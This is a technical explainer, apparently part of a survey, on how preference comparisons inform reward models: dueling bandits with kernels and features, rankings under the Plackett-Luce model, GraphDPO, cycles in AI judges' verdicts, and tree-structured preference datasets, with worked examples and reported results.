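Each random draw picks an option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. The learner therefore tries both options that look good and options it knows little about. As it becomes more certain, the two draws tend to produce the same option, and comparing that option with itself incurs no regret.

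Sui and colleagues mostly use a squared exponential kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. They place the options on a line from 0 to 1 and set ℓ to 0.2. If the first win raises the estimate for the winning option by 0.10, it raises the estimates of options at a distance of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 by 0.088, 0.061 and 0.014.

The Gaussian process records that an option won, but not which option it beat. The goal is to estimate each option's probability of beating the best one, so early on the learner overestimates options that have only beaten weak opponents. This bias shrinks as the opponents improve. For options treated as unrelated, Sui and colleagues prove that the learner settles on the best option and that its long-run regret grows as K ln T / Δ, where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best two options. The proof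 requires the probability of winning to depend roughly linearly on the difference in quality. They have no such proof for the version with a kernel, but conjecture that its regret would depend on the complexity of the kernel rather than the number of options.

In simulations with 30 options on a line, KernelSelfSparring had much less regret than BOPPER, an earlier method that models the result of every possible pair and takes far more computation. The two methods used different length scales, so this comparison isn't fully controlled. KernelSelfSparring also beat a variant with a separate learner for each pick, both on the line and on a 64-point square. All the test functions were smooth, so the simulations don't show what happens when the kernel is wrong. Sui and colleagues also mention that human raters can find it hard to compare very different options, while the algorithm assumes that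 the choice of options doesn't affect the quality of the feedback.

### Known features and a constant regret

*Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Chen and Frazier, 2016) describes similarity through features. The learner knows every option's features and the formula that combines them into a score, but not how much the user cares about each feature. If the options are responses, the features might be accuracy and brevity, and the score might be a weighted sum of the two.

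Knowing the features rules out most rankings. Twenty options can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. If the score is a weighted sum of two features, then for each of the 190 pairs, the weights that give both options the same score form a line through the origin in the plane of possible weights. A different option scores higher on each side of the line. The ranking is the same everywhere within a sector between neighboring lines, and there are at most 380 sectors, so the number of possible rankings can't exceed that.

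The algorithm, Comparing The Best, keeps a score for each possible ranking of the options. When option i beats option j, every ranking that places i above j gains a point, even if those rankings differ in where they place options that haven't been compared. The algorithm then finds the highest-scoring ranking and the highest-scoring ranking with a different top option, and duels their top options against each other.

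Chen and Frazier measure "weak regret", which is zero whenever the best option is one of the two on offer. This suits a recommendation site, where the user sees both items and takes the better one. They prove that the expected total weak regret stays below a constant, however long the learner runs.

The proof compares the score of the true ranking with that of a wrong one. The gap between them changes only when the learner compares two options that the rankings place in opposite orders. Each time, the true ranking gains the point with probability at least p, where p > 0.5 is the lowest probability with which a better option beats a worse one. The gap is therefore a random walk that drifts in favour of the true ranking. If both start level, the expected number of such comparisons made while the wrong ranking is level or ahead is at most p/(2p − 1)², which is 2.2 for p = 0.8 and 55 for p =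 0.55. The sum of these bounds over all the wrong rankings is finite. The learner can keep testing challengers forever without harm, because the other option in the pair is nearly always the best one.

The constant is large. For 20 options, two features and p = 0.8, the theorem's bound is about 144,000 times the gap in score between the best and worst options. A learner can lose at most that gap in each round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 144,000 duels. Without features, the bound grows far faster with the number of options. Chen and Frazier put the worst case at 2^N for N options, and a survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), repeats the figure. But N options have N! possible rankings, which exceeds 2^N once N reaches 4.

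In their simulations with 20 options, two features and p = 0.8, the algorithm did better than Winner Stays, an earlier algorithm that ignores features. It did worse than Winner Stays when it considered every conceivable set of duel results, including those that the features rule out. So the advantage came from the features, not from the way the algorithm picks its duels.

### What a comparison reveals about other pairs

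When scores are weighted sums of features, the learner can calculate how uncertain its estimate of the score difference is for any pair, even one no rater has seen. In the first section's notation, response a has the score θ · φ(a), where the features φ(a) are known and the weights θ are unknown. The score difference between responses a and b is therefore θ · z, where z = φ(a) − φ(b).

Before any comparisons, suppose the weights are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so their probability density is proportional to exp(−½ θᵀθ). Suppose also that each comparison gives a reading of θ · z with noise of variance 1. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the density by exp(−½ (reading − θ · z)²). Collecting the terms that are quadratic in θ from all the comparisons gives −½ θᵀVθ, where

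V = I + sum over comparisons of zzᵀ.

V is the information matrix. Each zzᵀ is an "outer product", a table with the product of the i-th and j-th entries of z in row i and column j. A normal distribution with −½ θᵀVθ in its exponent has covariance V⁻¹, so the variance of the score difference for any pair with feature difference z is

zᵀV⁻¹z.

Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and raters make eight comparisons. In each, one response scores one point higher on accuracy and one point lower on brevity than the other, so z = (1, −1). Then V has 9 on the diagonal and −8 elsewhere, and its inverse has 9/17 on the diagonal and 8/17 elsewhere.

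| Feature difference | Before | After 8 comparisons along (1, −1) | After 80 along (1, −1) | After 4 along (1, −1) and 4 along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |

The eight comparisons reduce the variance from 2 to 0.12 for every pair with the same difference, even if the responses are new. Raters have shown how they trade accuracy against brevity but not whether they value the two together, so the variance for (1, 1) stays at 2 no matter how many more comparisons of the same kind the developer collects. Nor can those comparisons bring the variance for a difference in accuracy alone below 0.5, because (1, 0) is half of (1, −1) plus half of (1, 1). Splitting the same eight comparisons between (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps the variance to at most 0.22 for every pair whose features differ by no more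 than in these examples.

Raters usually report only which response won. In the Bradley-Terry model, each zzᵀ then gets a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the first response wins. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses an information matrix with these weights. The weight is at most 0.25, so eight choices between evenly matched responses reduce the variance for (1, −1) to about 0.4. If the model gave one response a 95% chance of winning, eight choices would reduce it to about 1.1. A developer therefore learns most from comparing closely matched responses that differ in directions earlier comparisons did not cover.

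This is the same calculation as the Gaussian process in another form. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) shows that zᵀV⁻¹z is, up to scaling, the variance of a Gaussian process whose kernel compares pairs of options:

k((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d).

In the first section's example, where C was unrelated to A and B, the covariance of the pairs (A, C) and (B, C) is 0.8 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.8. One comparison of A with C, with noise variance 1, reduces the variance of the difference between A and C from 2 to 0.67. It also reduces the variance of the difference between B and C, which no one has compared, from 2 to 0.92.

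### When the kernel or the features are wrong

In the version with numerical readings, V depends on which pairs the raters compared but not on what they answered. The 0.12 in the table would be the same if the raters had answered at random, so a small variance is not evidence that the features are right.

When two responses have identical listed features, their difference is z = 0, so the calculated variance is zero before anyone has compared them. The model predicts with certainty that raters have no preference between them, and no number of comparisons can change that. If one response is rude and the developer left tone off the list, the model will never learn to prefer the polite one. A common fix is to give each response a private feature that no other response shares. If the weight of each private feature has variance 0.25, the pair starts with a variance of 0.5, and only comparisons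 that include at least one of the two responses can reduce it.

A kernel can be wrong in the same way. With a length scale of 0.2, it assumes a correlation of 0.61 between two options that are 0.2 apart. If the true length scale is 0.05, the options are practically unrelated. Each rating of one then makes the learner more confident in its estimate of the other while making that estimate worse, as happened with response B in the first section.

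This objection applies to the field correlations in the clinical study. They depend on the electrode array, but a patient's response also depends on which nerves survived the injury. Two patterns with nearly the same field could therefore have different effects on the same patient. CorrDuel could detect this only if the patient tried both patterns often enough for the direct results to outweigh those inferred from similar patterns, which is unlikely with thousands of patterns and 414 comparisons.

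For numerical ratings, researchers have bounded the worst-case regret when the kernel is wrong. Let ε be the largest gap between the true scores and the closest function that the kernel allows, and let γ measure how much can be learned from n ratings under that kernel. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Bogunovic and Krause proved a regret bound of γ√n + √γ × nε in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021). *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) improves this to √(γn) + nε.

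With 10,000 ratings, γ = 25 and ε = 0.01, the older bound is 3,000 and the newer one is 600, of which 100 comes from the error in the kernel. That part grows in proportion to the number of ratings and, if γ stays at 25, exceeds the rest after 250,000 ratings. From then on, more data hardly improves the guaranteed average loss per round. The newer algorithm achieves its bound by widening its margins of error in proportion to ε, so it keeps testing options that narrower margins would have ruled out. This requires a value for ε, but a developer who knew how wrong the kernel was would already know a good deal about the right one.

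Chen and Frazier's algorithm is more sensitive to wrong assumptions. Its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if it rules out the true ranking at the start, which can easily happen when the list of features is wrong. They advise ruling out only rankings that the model makes impossible and giving unlikely ones a low starting score, which later duels can correct. This protects against a wrong guess about the user's weights, but not against a missing feature.

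Developers can also fit the kernel to data instead of choosing it by hand. For a different algorithm in his thesis, Sui described each electrode pattern by the positions of its positive and negative electrodes and fitted the kernel to 351 earlier stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. The fit determined how far apart two patterns must be to count as different. The fitted kernel still depends on the description, which here had only four numbers. Reward models for language learn their features instead of using hand-written descriptions, which creates new difficulties that a later section covers. Developers can also keep a doubtful similarity measure and correct it by collecting some direct comparisons, an option also covered later.

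## Ranking several responses in one labelling task

When a labeller ranks several responses to one prompt, the ranking settles the order of every pair, so the developer can see which judgements overlap without a kernel or a list of features. OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT this way, having labellers rank between four and nine responses per prompt to speed up the work (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses orders K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

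When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset and trained on them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and predicting new ones less well. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass can update the model on the same text eight times. This reward model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

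OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a ranking together as one batch element, meaning one item in a training step. The loss for a ranking is

loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × sum over pairs of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, uses those scores for all 36 pairs, and makes one combined update. Handling the pairs separately would mean scoring 72 responses. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives every ranking the same weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. OpenAI reports that the reward model no longer overfitted and became much more accurate on held-out data.

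### How much a ranking is worth

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. There are 9! = 362,880 possible rankings, so a ranking carries at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 36 bits.

Mistakes overlap too. If a labeller misreads the worst response and puts it first, eight pairs are wrong at once.

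The usual statistical model of a ranking is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If r(k) is the score of the response in position k, the probability of the whole ranking is

P(ranking) = product over k of e^r(k) / (e^r(k) + e^r(k+1) + … + e^r(K)).

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of picking a response at each step is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The labeller picks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486.

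Splitting the ranking into pairs instead means multiplying three Bradley-Terry probabilities, which gives 0.471. Over all six possible rankings, these products add up to only 0.873. The remaining 0.127 is the probability of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking can't contain.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared splitting each ranking into pairs with fitting the whole ranking at once. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model. Both methods then converge to the true weights. Splitting works because each pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model. But fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance once there is enough data.

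Zhu and colleagues' error bounds for finite data are worse for the whole-ranking method by a factor of K². They think this comes from a loose proof, and their simulations support this. With three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error at both K = 4 and K = 9, with a wider gap at K = 9. They also cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven options.

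Let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. If K responses are equally good, a ranking of them is worth 2(K − H) independent comparisons when fitted as a whole and 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) when split into pairs.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Most bits a ranking can carry | Worth in independent comparisons, split into pairs | Worth in independent comparisons, fitted whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
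| 7 | 21 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

So splitting loses only about 12% of the information in a ranking of nine. Treating the 36 pairs as independent comparisons is a bigger mistake, because a developer who adds all 36 to the previous section's information matrix V will calculate a variance 3.3 times too small. OpenAI's loss function avoids the overfitting but doesn't measure how uncertain the scores are.

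Near-copies among the nine responses cause another kind of double counting. Choices among three or more responses can also show which responses the same people like. Later sections cover both topics.

### Comparing two groups at once

A rater can also produce many preference pairs by comparing groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that clusters short videos of a simulated robot by similarity. The user picks two groups, moves any outliers and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The program turns this choice into preferences between individual videos.

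Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried this interface and an ordinary pairwise one, spending 21 minutes giving feedback on each. They all taught a one-legged robot to hop. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences on average. Its error rate, measured against the task's known reward, was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise interface. Robots trained on the group preferences earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten participants this difference was not statistically significant.

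The 86.7% is calculated over pairs, and one preference rating can produce several pairs. If a user prefers one group of eight videos to another group of eight, that rating gives 64 possible pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues trained on all such pairs, the robots often got stuck with poor behaviour. The researchers therefore sampled only as many pairs as there were videos in the larger group, which would be eight in this example.

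They also simulated users on six tasks, giving each method the same number of preferences. Group comparisons chosen by an algorithm now did significantly worse than ordinary pairwise ones. Group comparisons that evenly covered the range from bad to good behaviour did best on average, though their lead over pairwise comparisons was not significant. The simulated users picked these groups using the true rewards, which real users could only estimate by watching the behaviour. One group comparison therefore seems to be worth much less than separate comparisons of all the pairs it generates, and its value depends on which groups the user compares.

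Unlike rankings, group comparisons are also only reliable if every member of the winning group is better than every member of the losing one. If the groups overlap in quality, the program will create some preferences that the user would reject on seeing the two videos side by side.

### Training on a graph of preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It gives a response y the score

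s(y) = β × log(probability of y under the current model / probability of y under the starting model)

and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores. Here β is a constant that the developer sets. Standard DPO takes one pair at a time. GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Pairs*, uses several responses to a prompt together.

The language model writes K responses, and the program sorts them into levels of quality. It draws an arrow from each response to every response on a lower level and none between responses on the same level. For each response i that beats at least one other, the loss is

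loss(i) = −log( e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + sum of e^s(j) over all responses j that i beats) ).

This is the Plackett-Luce probability of picking response i first from a set that contains i and every worse response. The program averages the loss over all responses that beat at least one other. With K = 2, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

GraphDPO differs from fitting a full ranking mainly in how it treats ties. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem, two right and two wrong, and all four have a score of 0. GraphDPO pushes both right answers up by the same amount and both wrong ones down by the same amount. A method that needs a strict ranking has to order the tied answers arbitrarily. The Plackett-Luce loss then pushes the two right answers up by 0.75 and 0.42 and the two wrong ones down by 0.08 and 1.08, in units of the step size, even though the answers in each pair are tied.

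Liu, Sun and colleagues tested GraphDPO on school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). They used two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, and eight attempts per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. PRO fits a strict Plackett-Luce ranking, and LiPO also trains on ranked lists.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
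| Before training | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO, best and worst attempt only | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with a reference solution added | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

Without reference solutions, increasing the number of attempts from two to four raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 92.0%, but using eight raised it only to 92.4%. Adding a correct reference solution as the top response raised accuracy by 3 percentage points with two attempts and by 0.3 with eight.

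These results are good evidence for leaving ties unbroken, but they provide little evidence about transitivity. Answers to the maths problems were either right or wrong, so the graph had only two levels and contained no chains. For APPS, the levels came from the share of hidden tests that a program passed, but only 17.8% of prompts produced three or more levels when the untrained model made eight attempts.

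The DPO baseline used only one pair per prompt, so the experiment doesn't compare training on the graph with training on all of its pairs. With two attempts, GraphDPO has the same preference loss as DPO, but it scored 88.8% on GSM8K against 87.1% for the DPO baseline. Part of the 5.4-point gap between DPO and GraphDPO with eight attempts may therefore come from the choice of pairs or from other training settings.

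All the preferences came from automatic checks of correctness. The method can account for doubtful comparisons by giving their arrows fractional weights, but Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Inferring a preference that nobody gave

If program A passes more tests than B, and B passes more than C, then A passes more than C, so comparisons by number of tests passed are always transitive. Comparisons taken from one labeller's ranking are also transitive, because the labeller had to put the responses in a single order. The labeller's preferences could still contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but the task gives the labeller no way to report it.

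When people or AI judges compare each pair separately, inferring A over C from verdicts for A over B and B over C is a guess. Suppose all six orders of the three responses are equally likely beforehand and each verdict is independently right 73% of the time. After those two verdicts, the chance that A is really better than C is 66%. A direct verdict for A over C, on its own, would make it 73%. An inferred verdict should therefore count for less than an observed one, even if the underlying preferences are perfectly consistent. It also adds no new information, so a developer who puts it into the dataset as an extra comparison counts the first two verdicts twice.

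The inference requires more than a fixed order of responses. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least the higher of those two win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C less than 60% of the time, no choice of scores will make the model fit.

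### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge every pair of responses separately, which makes cycles possible, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models judge groups of four responses from RewardBench2, a test set for reward models. Depending on the model, between 5% and 9% of the groups contained a cycle, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 62.5% of groups.

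For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the paper uses groups of three answers and treats a group as untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, which rules out a cycle.

A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied the judge's instructions, accuracy and cycles tended to rise together. One set of instructions gave 85.7% accuracy and cycles in 6.7% of groups, while another gave 76.8% accuracy and cycles in 2.3% of groups. The researchers explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, which can't be part of a cycle.

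Some methods treat cycles in the pairwise verdicts as signs of random error and remove the verdicts that cause them. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Counting wins ties A with B and C with D. All three cycles contain the verdict for D over A. Removing it leaves the order A, B, C, D, and wins minus losses give rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

Finding the smallest set of verdicts to remove is computationally hard for larger groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a fast approximation that ranks the responses mainly by wins minus losses and drops every verdict that contradicts the ranking.

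Sometimes the verdicts don't show which one is wrong. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the three verdicts in the cycle are equally suspect, so the choice of which to remove is arbitrary. Larger groups of responses give more evidence. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the removed verdicts were errors, although only 20% of all verdicts were. But these simulations assume that a true ranking exists and that errors are random, so they can't show that real cycles are noise.

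The gains in training were small. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a larger Qwen3 model as judge. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts graded by GPT-4.1, was 51.6 when the reward was the share of comparisons won and 52.9 when they first removed cycles. Each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of about 1. Removing verdicts from cycles at random gave 51.6, so the choice of which verdicts to remove seems to matter. But HodgeRank, an older method that fits scores to all the verdicts by least squares, reached 52.5, which is too close to 52.9 to tell which method is better.

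An earlier study, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), also found that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concluded that most cycles are noise. The improvement alone doesn't show this, because a single score per response can't represent a cycle, whatever its cause. Removing cycles could therefore help training even if some were real.

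### Cycles that more verdicts do not remove

Combining consistent rankings from several raters can produce a cycle even if no rater makes an error, which is known as Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three responses the same score. Removing one of these majority preferences would produce a clear order, but it would discard what two thirds of the raters prefer.

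In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that something similar happens within a single language model. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items many times in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

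The team then measured how much the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity and compared the result with simulated choices based on a single set of scores plus random noise. The models violated it more than the simulations did in nearly every case, even when the team fixed the wording of the question and the order of the options. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

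Chawla and colleagues explain this with a mixture model, in which the language model draws one of several sets of scores each time it answers and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with some extra randomness. The mixture model often predicted held-out choices better than a single set of scores did. The estimated number of sets, weighted by how often the language model uses them, ranged from 1 to almost 5.

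The evidence against pure noise is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 sets to compare city populations, a question with a right answer, so the sets needn't correspond to different values. In three of the four tasks, Gemma 4 31B needed only one set, although its choices broke transitivity there too. The items compared were also short, and cycles among long responses to a prompt may have other causes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept that different responses can be better on different criteria, such as accuracy and creativity, and that their method would then remove valid preferences.

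A developer can distinguish the two kinds of cycle by asking for more verdicts on each pair. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and Bradley-Terry noise, single verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle 13% of the time. Deciding each pair by the majority of nine verdicts lowers the rate to 0.6%. In the voting example, where a randomly chosen rater gives each verdict, the same change raises the rate from 33% to 63%, and the rate approaches 100% as more verdicts are added.

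Repeating every comparison is expensive, so developers of large datasets use cheaper checks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps a preference label if it agrees with a reward model aligned with human judgements and also with a second reward model, a set of AI judges, or both. The pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict the human-aligned model. The developers accept that preferences are partly cyclic, but still fit a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting labels as a consistent approximation.

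## Responses that share a beginning: tree-structured preference data

In the ranking tasks of the previous section, the language model wrote each response from scratch. It can also write several endings to the same beginning, so the developer knows exactly which text two responses share. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024) argue that such data can produce a better reward model from the same number of comparisons. They call these datasets "tree-based" and ordinary datasets, with independent responses, "chain-based".

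### Writing responses as branches

The program builds a tree for each prompt. The prompt is the root, every other node is a stretch of text, and every path from the root to a leaf is a complete response. The program repeats three steps until the tree is full:

1. Pick a node that can still take another branch.
2. Have the language model continue from the text up to that node until the response is complete.
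3. Cut the new text into segments and add them to the tree as a path to a new leaf.

In the experiments, each node had at most two branches and the tree had at most three levels, which allows up to eight responses per prompt. New branches began after punctuation such as a full stop. The program also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It started high so that branches would differ early on, and fell later to keep the endings coherent.

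The developer then draws random pairs of leaves for labelling. If two responses share a beginning, the labeller sees it once, as context, and compares only what follows. In one of the paper's examples, two smoothie recipes share a list of ingredients and differ in the blending instructions. But in a full tree with eight leaves, 16 of the 28 possible pairs share only the prompt, eight share only the first segment, and four share the first two segments.

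### The Induced Bayesian Network

Qiu and colleagues analyse how comparisons provide information about responses that nobody compared, using a graph they call an Induced Bayesian Network. Its nodes are all the possible responses to one prompt, including those the model never generated, and it has two kinds of edges.

A preference edge joins two responses that a labeller compared. If the labeller rated the first δ points higher than the second, the edge gives the difference between their scores a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on δ.

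An inductive bias edge, or similarity edge for short, joins two responses that the pretrained model relates to each other before it has seen any preferences. Two responses get a similarity edge if, across all the reward models that fine-tuning could make from one pretrained model, the score of one is informative enough about the score of the other. The distribution on this edge is centred at 0, so the two responses should score about the same, and its width varies from pair to pair.

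Evidence travels along paths made of both kinds of edges. If the errors on different edges are independent, then

estimated difference = sum of the δ's along the path

variance = sum of the variances along the path.

A similarity edge increases the variance of the estimate without changing its value. In the paper's example, a person prefers the claim that Python is the best programming language to the same claim about Java by 10 points, and prefers the Java claim to one about C by 5. The path from Python to C then gives an estimated difference of about 15 points, with a variance of 2 if each comparison has a variance of 1.

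Several paths usually connect two responses. Qiu and colleagues take the path with the smallest variance and call that variance the "inference distance". They judge a dataset by the average inference distance over all pairs of possible responses, and a lower average is better.

### A tree with four leaves

Suppose the language model writes four answers to a question about how to treat a minor burn:

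```
How should I treat a minor burn?
├── Hold it under cool running water ...
│   ├── L1: ... for 20 minutes, then cover it loosely.
│   └── L2: ... for 20 minutes, then rub butter into it.
└── Put ice on it ...
    ├── R1: ... until it stops hurting.
    └── R2: ... for at least an hour.
```

The developer assumes similarity edges with variance 0.5 between L1 and L2 and between R1 and R2. Comparisons have variance 1. A labeller compares L1 with R1 and puts L1 ahead by 2 points.

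| Pair | Best path | Estimated difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and R1 | Direct comparison | 2 | 1 |
| L1 and R2 | L1 – R1 – R2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| L2 and R1 | L2 – L1 – R1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| L2 and R2 | L2 – L1 – R1 – R2 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 and L2 | Similarity edge | 0 | 0.5 |
| R1 and R2 | Similarity edge | 0 | 0.5 |

One comparison between the branches therefore gives information about all four pairs that cross from one branch to the other, but not about which leaf is better within a branch. Comparing L1 with L2 would help rank those two leaves, but not leaves in different branches. If labellers only compared leaves within a branch, no chain of comparisons would link the water answers to the ice answers, and the developer could not tell which opening was better.

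The estimate for L2 and R1 shows the risk. L2 inherits credit for recommending running water, although it then recommends butter. If labellers would rate L2 three points below L1, R1 is one point better than L2, but the network estimates that L2 is better by two points, with a standard deviation of only 1.2.

A direct comparison of L1 with L2 should correct this, but the best-path rule can leave it unused. Suppose a labeller puts L1 three points ahead of L2. This comparison has a variance of 1 and the similarity edge has a variance of 0.5, so the similarity edge remains the best path and the estimated difference stays at 0. Combining the two with Bayes' rule would put L1 ahead by 1 point with a variance of 0.33. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a full calculation would use every path and describe their rule as an approximation. In their proofs, they do average repeated comparisons between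 the same two groups of responses.

### When the theorem favours trees

The main theorem compares the two kinds of dataset as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The result depends on how varied the possible responses are, which the function F(M) measures. All possible responses are divided into M clusters of roughly equal size, with similar responses kept together. F(M) is the lowest upper bound that any such division can achieve on the average variance between two responses in the same cluster, counting only similarity edges. It falls as M grows because responses in smaller clusters are more similar to each other.

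With I = F(1), the bounds on the average inference distance are as follows, leaving out constants:

| How F(M) falls | Variance of similarity steps | Independent responses | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| As I/M^α, with α between 0 and 1 | Stays large | I(ln n)^(1+α) / (n^α ln ln n) | I(ln n)^(2α) / n^α |
| As I/M^α, with α between 0 and 1 | Shrinks towards 0 | I^(2/(2+α)) / n^(α/(2+α)) | The same, times (ln n)^(2α/(2+α)) |
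| Logarithmically or more slowly | Either | Same as for the tree | Same as for independent responses |

Trees have the smaller bound only in the top row. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for trees on tasks with very diverse responses and little preference data.

A tree can reduce the variance of the similarity steps between comparisons. With independent responses, a path between two distant responses alternates between comparisons and similarity steps, because consecutive comparisons seldom share a response. If a path has four comparisons with a variance of 1 each and five similarity steps with a variance of 5 each, its total variance is 4 + 25 = 29. In a tree, one comparison ends and the next begins at leaves of the same subtree, which the theory assumes are very similar. If the five steps within subtrees have a variance of 0.5 each, and the steps from the two responses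 to their nearest subtrees have a variance of 6 each, the total is 4 + 2.5 + 12 = 18.5.

The first and last steps of the path add more to the bound in a tree because the subtrees start from randomly chosen responses and leave some regions uncovered. When every similarity step adds little, the tree can't reduce the contribution from the middle of the path by much, so its poorer coverage gives it the higher bound.

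All the entries in the table are upper bounds, so a smaller entry for trees doesn't prove that the uncertainty itself is lower. The bound for independent responses may just be looser. The advantage of trees also grows extremely slowly. In the top row, the bound for independent responses is (ln n)^(1−α) / ln ln n times the bound for trees. With n = 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, this ratio is about 1.4. With α = 0.8, the bound for trees is instead about 1.4 times the bound for independent responses, and it would become the smaller one again only when n had about 144,000 digits. The omitted constants could change these figures in either direction, and the paper doesn't estimate α for any real task.

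### Experiments on three tasks

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on conversation (the HH-RLHF dataset), school maths problems (GSM8K) and summaries of dialogues (DialogSum). They started from Alpaca-7B for conversation and from LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on each task for the other two. For each task they built two datasets of about 20,000 preference pairs each, one with independent responses and one with trees. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in place of human labellers.

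The team trained a reward model on each dataset, then used each reward model to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to new prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won.

| Task | Independent against starting model | Tree against starting model | Tree against independent |
|---|---|---|---|
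| Conversation | 72 | 78 | 74 |
| School maths | 57 | 65 | 63 |
| Dialogue summaries | 58 | 66 | 58 |
| Average | 62 | 70 | 65 |

GPT-4 both labelled the preference data and judged the results, so the tree-trained models may have done better partly by matching GPT-4's preferences more closely. The maths results are harder to explain that way, because the team also checked answers against the correct ones. Accuracy was 36% before training, 41% with DPO, 43% with the ordinary reward model and 51% with the tree-based one.

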